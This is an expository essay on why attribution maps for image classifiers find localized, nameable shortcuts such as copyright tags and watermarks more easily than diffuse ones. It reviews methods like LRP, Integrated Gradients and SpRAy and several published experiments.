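# Why attribution maps find localized, recognizable artifacts more easily than other shortcuts

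## How attribution maps are used to look for shortcuts

An attribution map is a picture that scores each pixel or region of an image by its contribution to a model's output. It is also called a saliency map or heatmap, since researchers usually show it as a colour overlay on the image. Attribution maps are a common way to inspect image classifiers, which are neural networks that sort pictures into classes using millions of weights that nobody can interpret directly. Much of the maps' good reputation comes from a few cases in which a classifier with excellent test scores turned out to depend on something irrelevant, such as a copyright tag in the corner of horse photographs, a hospital's marker on an X-ray, or the snow behind a wolf.

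The shortcuts in these stories may simply have been easy to find. The cue was compact, anyone could name it on sight, and often somebody already suspected it. From experiments in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) similarly concluded that maps and related tools can identify a model's reliance on a cue if the cue is visible and the practitioner knows about it beforehand.

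Suppose an auditor looks through a few hundred attribution maps, sees nothing odd and approves the model. If maps reveal localized, recognizable artifacts more easily than other shortcuts, the auditor has decent evidence that the model doesn't rely on tags or markers, but only weak evidence that it doesn't rely on something else.

### Shortcuts and reliance

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but has no lasting connection with the task. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could therefore classify the pictures by shape, by the number of white pixels (moons are smaller), or by position. It used position, so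 it did very well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to random guessing when the shapes appeared elsewhere.

The new pictures with the same layout are worrying because an ordinary test set consists of such pictures. Developers randomly split one pool of data into training and test sets, so a cue present throughout the pool appears in both. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, a 2022 paper on separating a model's strategies, notes that cross-validation, in which developers hold out each part of the data in turn for testing, cannot expose such a cue either.

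The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gives a more formal account. The set $F_{\text{relevant}}$ contains the input features that are relevant to solving a given task in the intended way. A correlation between the label and any feature outside that set is spurious, however strong it is. Some spurious correlations exist in the world, such as the one between waterbirds and water, where they mostly sit. Others arise from how people collected the data, as when only the waterbird pictures have a photographer's signature.

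The survey uses "shortcut" only for a spurious correlation that a model actually uses. It is clearer to define a shortcut separately from its use, so that a dataset can contain a shortcut that a particular model does not rely on. A model relies on a cue if its output changes when someone adds, removes or alters that cue. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a cancer classifier whose training scans carry a telltale timestamp. The model might use the timestamp, or it might use only medical signs, as doctors do. A correct map should highlight the timestamp only if the model uses it.

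An auditor who knows about the timestamp has little need for a map because, as Zhou and colleagues note, they can compare the model's predictions on pairs of images with and without the artifact. But for almost any real dataset, nobody can list every possible artifact in advance, so people compute maps and inspect the highlighted regions for things that shouldn't matter. This procedure assumes that a map can reveal a shortcut, which researchers rarely make explicit, according to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*.

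### How the methods produce their scores

There is no agreed definition of "contribution", and the common methods put quite different quantities behind the same colours.

Gradient methods take the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel, so a pixel ranks high if a tiny change in it would change the score a lot. Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, object that this explains the change in the prediction rather than the prediction itself. SmoothGrad, a variant, produces a less noisy map by averaging the gradient over many slightly perturbed copies of the image.

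Integrated Gradients averages each pixel's gradient along a straight path from a baseline image, often plain black, to the real image. It then multiplies that average by the difference between the pixel and its baseline value, so that the scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the two images. A pixel identical to the baseline therefore always scores zero, even if the model uses it.

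Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, begins with the output $f(x)$ and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. Neuron $i$ takes a share of the relevance of each neuron $j$ in the layer above, in proportion to its contribution $z_{ij}$ to that neuron's activation:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}} R_j$$

The total stays the same from layer to layer, as *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) stresses, so the pixel scores sum to $f(x)$.

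Grad-CAM uses a late layer of the network, whose output is a set of coarse grids that each show where in the image some learned pattern occurs. It weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score over that grid, adds the weighted grids, sets negative values to zero and enlarges the result to the size of the image. Since the grids may have only 7 × 7 cells, the map is smooth and imprecise.

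LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) uses only the network's inputs and outputs. It cuts the image into patches, hides random selections of them and records the network's output each time. It then fits a linear model that predicts the output from which patches were visible, and uses each patch's coefficient as its score.

Every method produces a set of numbers attached to locations in the input. Samek and Müller point out that such a map does not connect the marked pixels with any object or concept, so the viewer has to do that. They add that it does not show whether two marked features matter separately or only in combination.

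### Four steps from a shortcut to its detection

An auditor can justifiably report a shortcut only after four conditions are met. The evidence must be concentrated in a few pixels. A person must recognize what those pixels show, and must judge it irrelevant to the task. Finally, an intervention test must show that the model relies on the cue. This test adds, removes or alters the cue and measures the change in the output.

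Concentration matters because a score attached to a place can only point to a cue that has a place. Zhou and colleagues measure a map's success by the share of all attribution that falls on the pixels $F$ carrying the cue:

$$\text{Attr\%}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |s_i|}{\sum_{i=1}^{D} |s_i|}$$

where $s_i$ is the score of pixel $i$ and $D$ is the number of pixels. If a watermark fills 2 percent of the image and collects nearly all the attribution, the map has found something. If the cue fills the whole image, the share is 1 for every possible map, including one made of random numbers. The measure then has nothing to tell an investigator, and neither does the map.

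Concentration can also fail when a model relies on the absence of a cue. Zhou and colleagues imagine a dataset in which every image has a watermark along its top or bottom edge, depending on the class. A model could assign an image to one class because its top edge is empty, and the correct map would then highlight a blank strip. An exercise in the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) shows something similar. In its training set, every automobile picture has a 5 × 5 white marker in the top-left corner, and no cat picture does. The gradient map highlighted that corner in 96 percent of test images with the marker and 56 percent of those without it. Grad-CAM did so in 100 and 92 percent. An auditor who didn't know about the marker would see a hot spot on an empty corner in a clean image and might well dismiss it as noise.

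A person must still recognize what a heatmap highlights, and Samek and Müller concede that interpreting one "can be difficult and erroneous." *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes how experts missed a cue that had a definite location in the image. One of their networks had learned to recognize aeroplanes partly by the padding, the filler that software adds at the borders to make a picture square. The researchers inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand and did not notice this. They found the padding only after an algorithm had grouped similar heatmaps and an unexpected group stood out among the aeroplanes.

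The number of images adds to the difficulty. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) notes that most analyses of this kind examine images one at a time and lack a statistical test across the dataset. Its method divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by attribution and compares the rankings between models. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) instead adds up scores over meaningful segments, such as a visible object, to catch shortcuts that occur in only a small fraction of the images. Both methods save people much of the manual inspection. But because they still combine scores by region, I expect them to be of little help with a cue that isn't tied to a region.

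Even when an auditor recognizes what a map highlights, the map can't show whether it is irrelevant, because that depends on the task. In the waterbird example of *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, the background is a spurious cue if the aim is to classify birds by their features, but the proper cue if the aim is to classify them by habitat. Geirhos and colleagues write that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", and Adebayo and colleagues leave the judgment to domain experts. Samek and Müller mention a classifier that recognized boats by the water around them. A reader of the map could easily accept the water as sensible context until the model is given a picture of a boat on a trailer. A person without medical training could just as easily mistake a real sign of disease for an artifact.

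The intervention test is necessary because a map can highlight a cue that the model ignores. Adebayo and colleagues saw this happen with tags, so they test for reliance without using a map. They take images that lack the cue and that the model does not assign to the class paired with the cue in training. Then they add the cue and count how often the prediction switches to that class. They classify a model as relying on the cue if its prediction switches more than 85 percent of the time, and as normal if the rate stays below 10 percent for every class and every cue they tested.

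Tests that remove a suspected cue can also mislead. If either of two cues is enough for the model, removing one leaves the output unchanged, and the investigator may wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use it. Zhou and colleagues raise this problem with evaluations that delete features one by one. A crude edit can cause the opposite error. Covering a tag with a black rectangle may change the output because the rectangle is unfamiliar to the model, even if the model doesn't use the tag. If a cue runs through the whole image, it may be unclear what removing it would mean.

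### Localized and nameable are different properties

Calling a cue "easy" conflates two properties, being localized and being nameable. A cue is localized if it stays within a small, connected part of the image, and diffuse if it spreads over so much of the image that no small region contains it. A cue is nameable if a person who sees the highlighted region can say what the cue is. Both localized and diffuse cues can be nameable or not, and all four combinations occur.

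| | Nameable | Hard to name |
|---|---|---|
| **Localized** | Hospital tag on an X-ray | Blur in the background |
| **Diffuse** | Painting style | Frequency pattern |

Blur is hard to classify. Adebayo and colleagues call it spatially localized because they blurred only the background and so know which pixels carry the cue, but a background can take up most of a picture. They also call it "non-visible". A map might highlight exactly the right area, but the reader would see scenery there and conclude that the model was using the scenery, not the blur.

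Painting style is the reverse. If every training picture of one class looks like a watercolour, a person can see that by looking at the pictures, but there is no particular spot for the map to highlight. A frequency pattern is a regularity in how finely light and dark alternate across an image. Geirhos and colleagues describe high-frequency patterns that serve as shortcuts and are almost invisible to the human eye. Neither the map nor the picture helps much in finding these.

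Experiments do not cover these four cells evenly. To score a map, researchers need to know which pixels it should highlight, so they use a planted shortcut, a cue they add to the training data themselves. Zhou and colleagues require every planted change to affect only part of the image, and all three cues that Adebayo and colleagues planted are localized. The requirement is reasonable, but it means that scores from such tests apply mainly to the top row of the table.

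### Discovery and confirmation

The remaining part of the deflationary reading concerns whether investigators suspected the cue before they saw the map. A map led to discovery if it gave them their first reason to suspect the cue, and served as confirmation if they used it to check an existing suspicion. Confirmation is useful, but an auditor who doesn't yet suspect a particular cue needs discovery.

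The horse photographs give an example of each. Lapuschkin and colleagues report that the heatmap highlighted a corner of the image, and a closer look at the dataset then revealed the tag. A year later, *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) described a new network trained on the same collection, and its map highlighted the tag again. By then the tag was well known, and the paper presents the result as a confirmation.

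Telling which of the two occurred requires a record of the order of events. The best evidence would be dated notes, written before anyone computed a map, listing the artifacts the team had in mind. It also helps to know how many maps the team looked at before finding the one that highlighted the artifact, and how they chose the images to explain, since people who pick out scans with a tag have already thought of the tag. Other evidence, such as a drop in accuracy at a new hospital, may have come before the maps. A published figure of a heatmap over a tag doesn't include any of this information.

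The practical advice in the literature is mostly about confirming a suspected shortcut. Adebayo and colleagues tell practitioners to compute maps for images that contain the suspected cue, and for the class that the cue accompanies, which requires already having a cue in mind. *Introduction to Computer Vision* likewise recommends its tools but says they work "only if you know to check".

Experimenters who plant a shortcut can study discovery directly, because they control who knows about it. Adebayo and colleagues did this in two ways. First, they compared maps from a model that relied on a cue with maps from a normal model, using only images without the cue. If the two sets of maps look alike, an auditor who has no images with the cue gets no warning. Second, they ran a study with 200 participants. They told one randomly chosen group about possible spurious cues, left the other group uninformed,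 and asked everyone whether they would recommend the model for deployment.

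## The copyright tag on horse photographs

The best-documented case of a shortcut found with attribution maps comes from PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs labeled for 20 kinds of object. Researchers had used it as a benchmark for years when Lapuschkin and colleagues found that about a fifth of its horse pictures had a small copyright tag at the bottom or bottom left. The tagged pictures came from a single horse-themed website. One of the two classifiers the team examined relied on the tag.

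### The classifier and its map

That classifier was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that doesn't use a neural network. It describes many small patches of the image by the directions of the edges in them, compares these descriptions with a vocabulary of 256 typical patch patterns, and condenses the result into a long list of numbers, the Fisher vector. It computes separate vectors for the whole image, for three strips of it and for its four quarters, and joins them. A linear model turns the joined vector into a score for each class, so it can give a pattern in the bottom-left quarter a weight that the same pattern doesn't get elsewhere. Lapuschkin and colleagues think this is one reason the classifier learned cues tied to a position, along with the small size and low diversity of the training set.

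The team compared the Fisher vector classifier with a neural network that had first learned from the much larger ImageNet collection. They measured average precision, which is high if a model ranks pictures with the object above pictures without it. On horses the Fisher vector classifier reached 80.45 percent and the network 81.60, although over all 20 classes the network led by 72.12 to 59.99. The near-tie on horses gave no reason to examine that class, since the two models were also within a point of each other on chairs and sofas. When the team compared the models' performance class by class, birds, dogs and sheep stood out.

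The maps from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) differed between the two classifiers. For a tagged picture, the network's map highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's map highlighted the lower left corner. The second map was coarse because the method had to spread each patch's relevance evenly over its pixels, but it was precise enough to single out a corner. When the maps were averaged over the horse class, the Fisher vector classifier's relevance was still concentrated along the bottom and in the bottom-left corner, while the network's was concentrated around the centre. The team then examined the photographs more closely and saw the tags.

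### Removing the tag and pasting it elsewhere

Maps sometimes highlight watermarks that a model doesn't use, so Lapuschkin and colleagues tested whether the classifier relied on the tag. When they removed the tag from a horse picture that the classifier had recognized, it no longer detected a horse. The relevance in the corner vanished and the rest of the map stayed the same. The same edit hardly changed the output of the other model, a neural network. The classifier had also correctly found no horse in a picture of a sports car on a green meadow, but it detected one after they pasted the tag into the picture.

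The two edits are much more convincing together than either is alone. Removing the tag from a horse photograph might lower the horse score only because it leaves an unfamiliar smudge, but that wouldn't explain why adding the tag to a photograph of a car raises its horse score. Because both edits were demonstrated on individual pictures, they show that the tag can decide a prediction, but not how often it does.

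The team also divided the test set's horse pictures by whether they had the tag. The Fisher vector classifier recognized a considerably larger share of the horses in tagged pictures than in untagged ones, while the network did about equally well on both. This comparison covers many more pictures, but it is weaker evidence that the classifier relies on the tag, because photographs from one website probably have other features in common.

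A second cue in the same pictures shows how such a comparison can mislead. Many of the horses were jumping hurdles at tournaments, and both models did better on pictures with hurdles. According to the LRP maps, only the Fisher vector classifier used the hurdles. The network's relevance fell on the horses, photographed from the front in mid-jump, and on the riders' knees. Without the maps, someone could easily have concluded from the statistics that both models used the hurdles.

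### Whether anyone would have seen it anyway

Lapuschkin and colleagues concede that "a very attentive human observer" might have noticed the tag, since it was visible in the data, but they suppose that no one did. Their explanation, that people who check a picture labelled "horse" look at the horse, is plausible. They also write that the artifact went undetected for almost a decade and would probably still be undetected without methods such as LRP.

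The last claim goes further than the evidence. Nobody asked the benchmark's many users what they had noticed, and a user who noticed a copyright line would have had little reason to publish that. Someone who spent an hour looking for anything odd in the horse pictures would quite likely have found the text, which was on about a fifth of them. The map gave the team a reason to look in that corner, which is enough to make this a discovery. It is a fairly clean one, since the scores pointed elsewhere and there is no sign that the team had tags in mind. But the map was then easy to interpret, because the hot spot lay on printed text.

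### Spectral Relevance Analysis

Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), the algorithm that led to the discovery of the aeroplane padding, sorts the attribution maps for a whole class into groups, which a person then inspects. The team had already found the copyright tag by manual inspection when they ran SpRAy on the horse photographs, so this run tested the method on a case where they knew the answer.

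SpRAy first computes an LRP map for every image in the class. It then reduces each map to 400 numbers by summing the relevance within each cell of a 20 × 20 grid. Grids of 5 × 5, 10 × 10 and 50 × 50 cells gave similar results.

Next it builds a similarity graph, in which each map is a point with links to the maps most like it. For $n$ images, it sets $w_{ij} = 1$ if map $j$ is among the $k = \log n$ nearest neighbours of map $i$, or the reverse, and $w_{ij} = 0$ otherwise. Let $W$ be the matrix of these links and $D$ the diagonal matrix that holds the number of links of each map. The graph Laplacian is

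$$L = D - W$$

and its eigenvalues show how the graph divides. If the maps fell into four groups with no links between them, exactly four eigenvalues would be zero. Real groups nearly always have a few links between them, so the analyst looks for several eigenvalues close to zero followed by a sudden jump, the eigengap. The number of eigenvalues before the jump is the number of groups. A standard clustering algorithm then assigns each map to a group, using the eigenvectors. (In practice the team used a normalized version of $L$, so that they could compare classes of different sizes.) An optional last step, t-SNE, draws the maps as points on a plane so that a person can see the groups.

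The eigenvalues for the Fisher vector classifier's horse maps had clear gaps after the third and fourth. In one of the four groups, relevance fell on horses and riders, in another on hurdles and similar surroundings, and in the other two on the tag. The team also clustered the photographs and the network's maps. In both cases the largest gap came after the first eigenvalue, which indicates a single group. So the Fisher vector maps isolated the tagged photographs, which sorting by appearance would not have done.

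This procedure strongly favours cues that stay in one place. After the shrinking step, a map contains the amount of relevance in each cell but not what the cell shows, and the graph compares maps cell by cell. If two maps each have one unit of relevance, all of it in a single cell, the distance between them is 0 if it is the same cell and $\sqrt{2}$ if it is not, even when both cells contain the same tag. For example, the tag on the horse photographs produced two groups because one contained portrait pictures and the other landscape pictures, and resizing both to the same square grid presumably moved and stretched the tag differently.

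A cue can be large and still form a group if its position is consistent. When the team ranked the 20 classes by how clearly the Fisher vector maps separated, boats came second, after horses. The classifier was using the water at the bottom of the picture, and it counted parts of the boats as evidence against "boat" where they hid the water. A cue spread evenly over the image would be harder to catch, since its maps might have no distinctive hot cells. And if the model used a cue in the same way on every picture of a class, the maps could form a single group, with no eigengap to reveal the cue.

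SpRAy also doesn't name the groups it finds. The researchers called one "tag in portrait pictures" after looking at the pictures in it. Naming the aeroplane padding took more work, because the software had made it by repeating each picture's border pixels. In one group of aeroplane pictures, the maps highlighted the top and bottom edges, where only blue was visible.

The researchers guessed that the network had learned to expect borders without structure, and tested this on the whole class. They replaced the padding with mirrored image content, a random colour, sky blue or random noise, or cropped the picture to avoid padding. Every change lowered the average aeroplane score. Noise lowered it most, and sky blue lowered it less than cropping or a random colour did. In pictures without aeroplanes, borders of a suitable constant colour raised the aeroplane score. The effect was larger for the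 roughly 3,800 landscape pictures, padded at the top and bottom, than for the roughly 900 portrait pictures, padded at the sides. These tests are better evidence of reliance than the edits to the horse pictures because they cover whole sets of images and several kinds of change.

### When the cue moves around

*Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (Hinns and Martens, 2025) criticizes SpRAy for this dependence on position. A watermark that appears in different corners, the paper argues, would probably end up in several clusters instead of one. In its own method, Segment Attribution Tables, a segmentation model, which outlines and labels the things in a picture, divides each image into named segments. For segment $i$, with $Z_i$ pixels and attribution scores $A_{x,y}$, the table records the mean

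$$\bar{a}_i = \frac{1}{Z_i} \sum_{(x,y) \in i} A_{x,y}$$

The method ranks the segments by the absolute value of this mean, with rank 1 going to the segment with the most attribution per pixel. It then averages the ranks of segments with the same name, such as "ear", across images, regardless of where they appear in each image.

Hinns and Martens tested this with a planted shortcut. They put watermarks with varying text into a random corner of zebra pictures, left the horse pictures clean, and trained networks to tell the two animals apart, varying the share of zebra pictures with a watermark. The watermark segment clearly stood out in the tables once that share reached about 15 percent. The networks' accuracy hardly differed between clean and fully watermarked test pictures until the share passed 25 percent. At the extreme, a network classified every watermarked picture as a zebra and every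 clean one as a horse, and its accuracy was 50 percentage points lower on clean pictures. The shortcut was therefore visible in the tables before the usual test revealed a problem, and at a prevalence below that of the tag in the PASCAL horse pictures.

The experiment's weakness is that the researchers told the segmentation model to look for a watermark. The model can choose segments by itself, but here they gave it a list of twelve. They had drawn up the list for ImageNet zebras by asking ChatGPT for characteristic regions and editing its answer. For the watermark test, they replaced the least influential entry, "neck", with "watermark". The experiment therefore shows that the method can confirm a suspected cue whose position varies, but not that an investigator who had never thought of watermarks would have found them. The paper itself criticizes an earlier method, Global Saliency, for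 requiring the investigator to choose the segment in advance, and acknowledges that prompting a segmentation model takes expert oversight.

The segmentation model must also be able to outline whatever a name refers to. It could do this for rock, water and sea, which are large but have edges and everyday names, in a second experiment on pictures of actions such as climbing and diving, each of which nearly always took place in the same surroundings. These segments had less influence on a network whose training data included more varied scenes. It is hard to think of a prompt that would make a segmentation model outline an image's sharpness or overall colour balance.

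### Unprompted finds in ImageNet

In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) provide better evidence for open-ended discovery. They searched all 1,000 ImageNet classes, without a list of suspected cues, for cues they call harmful. A harmful cue is enough on its own to make a classifier predict the class when the object is absent.

Their method first looks for patterns inside the network. For each class $k$, they take the activations of the last layer before the output, weight them by their importance for the class, and apply principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the training pictures of that class differ most. The class score then splits into one contribution per component, plus a constant:

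$$f_k(x) = \sum_{l} \alpha_l^{(k)}(x) + c_k$$

One component for "hummingbird" responded to bird feeders, which appeared in 15 percent of the hummingbird pictures. To see what a component responds to, the researchers looked at the five training pictures with the highest $\alpha_l$, Grad-CAM maps for the component, and a synthetic picture made by changing a plain grey image until $\alpha_l$ was as large as possible. They used a network trained to withstand small malicious changes to its input, because synthetic pictures made with an ordinary network look like noise.

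A person reviewed ten components per class, which took about 45 seconds a class and 13 hours in total. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features remained in 233 classes, including graffiti for freight cars, eucalyptus leaves for koalas and water jets for fireboats. This is a much larger discovery than the horse tag. The attribution map was only one of three aids, though, and the network's components had sorted the pictures before anyone looked at a map.

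To test how much classifiers rely on these cues, Neuhaus and colleagues selected 100 of the features and, for each one, collected 75 real photographs that showed the cue without the object. They then measured how well various classifiers separated these photographs from genuine pictures of the class. The measure is the probability that a classifier gives the genuine picture the higher class score, so a model that ignores the cue should come close to 1. The network used for the search averaged 0.630. A vision transformer trained only on the standard ImageNet data averaged 0.850, and the same design averaged 0.917 when first trained on a larger version of ImageNet. A photograph was included only if at least two of four classifiers mistook it for the class, so the scores are useful for comparing models but don't show how often a classifier would label an ordinary picture of a bird feeder "hummingbird".

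In another test, which came closer to removing the cue, the researchers deleted the positive contribution of the spurious components from the class scores. For the network used in the search, the average rose from 0.630 to 0.763, while ImageNet accuracy fell only from 57.4 to 56.8 percent.

Every cue on the list can be named because the reviewer could mark a component as spurious only if the synthetic picture mainly showed an object that didn't belong to the class, the five training pictures consistently showed that object, and the Grad-CAM maps mostly highlighted areas outside the class object. Many of the cues are localized, such as the feeder or a flag on a flagpole. Others, such as the forest behind mountain bikes, can fill much of the picture but still occupy a region separate from the object. A blur, a colour cast or a texture on the animal itself would have failed at least one of the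 three conditions, however strongly the network relied on it. The count also depends on how strict the criteria are. Neuhaus and colleagues compare their search with an earlier one that used looser criteria and reported 630 features in 357 classes.

### Unprompted finds in models trained without labels

In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues looked for similar faults in models that learn from images without class labels. *Nature Machine Intelligence* later published the work as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*. Other developers build classifiers on top of such models, so a single fault can spread to many applications.

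Several of these models produce no class score for a map to explain. They turn each image into a list of numbers, and two images count as similar if their lists have a large dot product. The team therefore used BiLRP, an extension of LRP that divides the similarity among pairs of patches, one from each image. When PubMedCLIP, a medical model, compared two chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients, the pairs that contributed most contained text printed on the scans. For two images of garbage trucks, CLIP, a general model trained on captioned images, linked a text logo in the lower left corner of both. For pictures of fish, all three general models the team examined responded to the people in the photographs rather than the fish.

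To check that the cues mattered, the team trained simple classifiers on top of the models and measured their accuracy on the original test pictures and on altered sets where the cue no longer helped. They used an ordinary supervised network for comparison.

| Model | Trucks, original | Trucks, logo on every picture | Fish, original | Fish, only pictures with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 |
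| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 |
| BarlowTwins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 |
| Supervised | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 |

The truck result is stronger than the fish result. Adding the logo hurt only CLIP, the one model whose similarity links had pointed to it, and CLIP recovered to 85.0 percent when the researchers removed the internal features that responded most to text. The fish test selects different pictures instead of editing the same ones, so part of the drop may occur because the selected pictures are harder.

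All three cues are compact and easy to name, and they are not entirely new. Kauffmann and colleagues note that earlier work had already shown that supervised models used the truck logo, and by 2024 text on X-rays was among the best-known shortcuts in the field. BiLRP has the advantage that nobody needs to specify these cues in advance, but researchers who had read that literature would have recognized text in a hot spot immediately.

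Their last case is D2Neighbors, a simple detector of manufacturing defects that measures how far a picture lies from its nearest neighbours among pictures of intact products. It did surprisingly well on five kinds of product, including bottles and pills. The pixel maps mostly highlighted the actual defects, as they should, but a noticeable part of the score came from irrelevant background pixels. The maps did not show what about the background mattered.

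To find out, the team explained the score in terms of frequencies as well as pixels. The discrete cosine transform rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns $v_k$, from coarse to fine, without losing anything:

$$\sum_k v_k v_k^\top = I$$

The researchers could therefore insert the transform and its inverse in front of the model without changing any output, and use LRP to assign relevance to the wave patterns in between. The background contributions came mostly from high frequencies, so this cue was diffuse and hard to name. There were faint signs of a problem in the ordinary map, but the researchers had to represent the image differently to identify it.

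The test changed the software that shrinks the photographs. The original method kept fine pixel-level variation and the new one smoothed it away, which most people would consider an improvement. D2Neighbors' F1 score, which combines missed defects and false alarms, fell from 0.92 to 0.80, and the share of defective products it missed rose from 4 to 26 percent. It is debatable whether these high frequencies were a shortcut in the strict sense, because losing them lowered the anomaly scores of all products, so they may never have helped to tell defective products from intact ones. But the model did rely on them, and when the team added a blur at the input, the F1 score was 0.94 with the old software and 0.93 with the new.

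## Planted watermarks on cat and dog photographs

A copyright tag is bright and has sharp edges, so a method that favoured such structures would highlight it whatever the model had learned. The pasting tests in the horse study were needed to rule this out. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, asked whether a watermark is highlighted because the model relies on it or only because of its visual prominence, meaning its brightness, contrast and edges.

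### Three training sets

The team took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three versions of the collection. In the confounded version, 80 percent of the dogs and 20 percent of the cats have a watermark, so the watermark predicts the label. In the balanced version, half of each class has it, so it doesn't help distinguish cats from dogs. The clean version has no watermarks. The watermark is a pale, translucent logo with lettering. It appears near the top of the picture and covers about 12 percent of the pixels.

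The team trained 25 small convolutional networks on each version and tested them on all three versions of a separate set of photographs. They measured AUROC, the probability that a network gives a random dog picture a higher "dog" score than a random cat picture. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect network scores 1.

| Trained on | Confounded test | Balanced test | Clean test |
|---|---|---|---|
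| Confounded | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
| Balanced | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| Clean | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

The test photographs differ only in their watermarks, so the table amounts to an intervention test on whole sets of pictures. The confounded networks' scores fell from 0.92 to 0.79 once the watermark no longer went with the label, so they do use it. They did better on clean pictures, which had no watermark to mislead them, but still worse than the networks trained on clean pictures, probably because they had learned less about the animals.

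### Where the attribution fell

The team then computed maps for every test photograph, with and without the watermark, using Integrated Gradients, Deconvolution, Gradient SHAP and two variants of LRP. Deconvolution traces the class score back through the network and discards negative values along the way. Gradient SHAP is a randomized variant of Integrated Gradients. LRP-ε adds a small constant to the denominator of the sharing rule to keep it stable, while LRP-αβ handles positive and negative contributions separately and gives the positive ones twice the weight.

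For each map, the team calculated the relative importance on the watermark. If $W$ is the set of watermark pixels, $D$ the number of pixels in the image and $s_i$ the score of pixel $i$, this is

$$\text{RIW} = \frac{\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{i \in W} |s_i|}{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} |s_i|}$$

A value of 1 means the watermark's pixels get as much attribution as the average pixel. The watermark covers 12 percent of the pixels, so at a value of 2 it gets about 24 percent of the attribution. For comparison, the team applied the same formula to the output of a Laplace filter, an edge detector that compares each pixel with its four neighbours and doesn't use the network.

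These are the averages for cat pictures with the watermark:

| Method | Confounded networks | Balanced networks | Clean networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| LRP-ε | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |

The edge filter scored 1.79 on the same pictures, slightly higher than any of the five methods scored for the balanced networks. Without the watermark, the same area scored between 0.99 and 1.24. Dog pictures and randomly positioned watermarks gave similar results.

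Across all three kinds of network, whether the picture had a watermark explained 45 percent (Deconvolution) to 67 percent (LRP-ε) of the variance in relative importance. Whether the network was trained on confounded or balanced data explained 2 to 3 percent. Clark and colleagues conclude that these maps depend mainly on visual prominence and only a little on what the model learned.

Attribution to the watermark was highest in the clean networks, which were trained without watermarks. The maps may still be correct to highlight it, because the unfamiliar watermark disturbed these networks' output even though they never learned it as a shortcut. Their AUROC fell from 0.898 on clean pictures to 0.871 on balanced ones and 0.847 on confounded ones. The extra fall on confounded data, where most watermarks are on dogs, suggests that the watermark tended to lower the "dog" score.

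The balanced networks are a better control. Their AUROC hardly depends on where the watermarks are, yet four of the five methods gave the watermark about 1.7 times the average attribution. Individual outputs may still have changed, since changes on different pictures could cancel out in the AUROC. Even so, an auditor who took the highlighted watermark for a shortcut would be wrong.

The maps also barely highlighted the absence of a watermark, although an empty strip at the top of a picture is evidence for "cat" in the confounded data. In cat pictures without a watermark, that strip scored 1.01 to 1.17 for the confounded networks and 0.99 to 1.08 for the balanced ones.

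### Inverted colours

The watermark is bright and full of edges, and either property could attract attribution. To separate the two, the team stored the same pictures with 0 for white and 1 for black, the reverse of the usual encoding, and trained new networks on them. The networks classified about as well as before, and the confounded ones again did much worse on balanced data. The edge filter's results also stayed the same, because reversing the scale doesn't change the absolute difference between neighbouring pixels.

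Several maps changed drastically. Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε now gave the watermark's area less attribution when the watermark was there than when it wasn't. Integrated Gradients did the same for the confounded and balanced networks. Only Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still tended to give more attribution to the watermark, which suggests that they respond mainly to edges.

This is unsurprising given how the methods calculate their scores. With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients multiplies a pixel's average gradient by its value. If the average gradient is 0.5, a pale pixel with the value 0.9 scores 0.45, but with the inverted value 0.1 it scores 0.05. The new networks have different gradients, but the multiplication still favours pixels with larger values.

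Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, had isolated this effect in a stricter experiment. They subtracted 1 from every pixel of a set of handwritten digits and adjusted the network's first layer to compensate, so that every output and gradient stayed the same. The maps from LRP and from Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline still changed, but those from Integrated Gradients with a black baseline did not. When they instead added a checkerboard pattern and compensated for it, the checkerboard appeared in that method's map too.

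Three of the five methods respond to the size of the stored pixel values, so "visual prominence" does not quite describe the cause. The pale logo looks the same to a person under either encoding, but these methods assign it less attribution under the inverted encoding, even though the confounded networks demonstrably use it. An auditor could therefore overlook even a localized, readable cue.

### Lightness across the whole image

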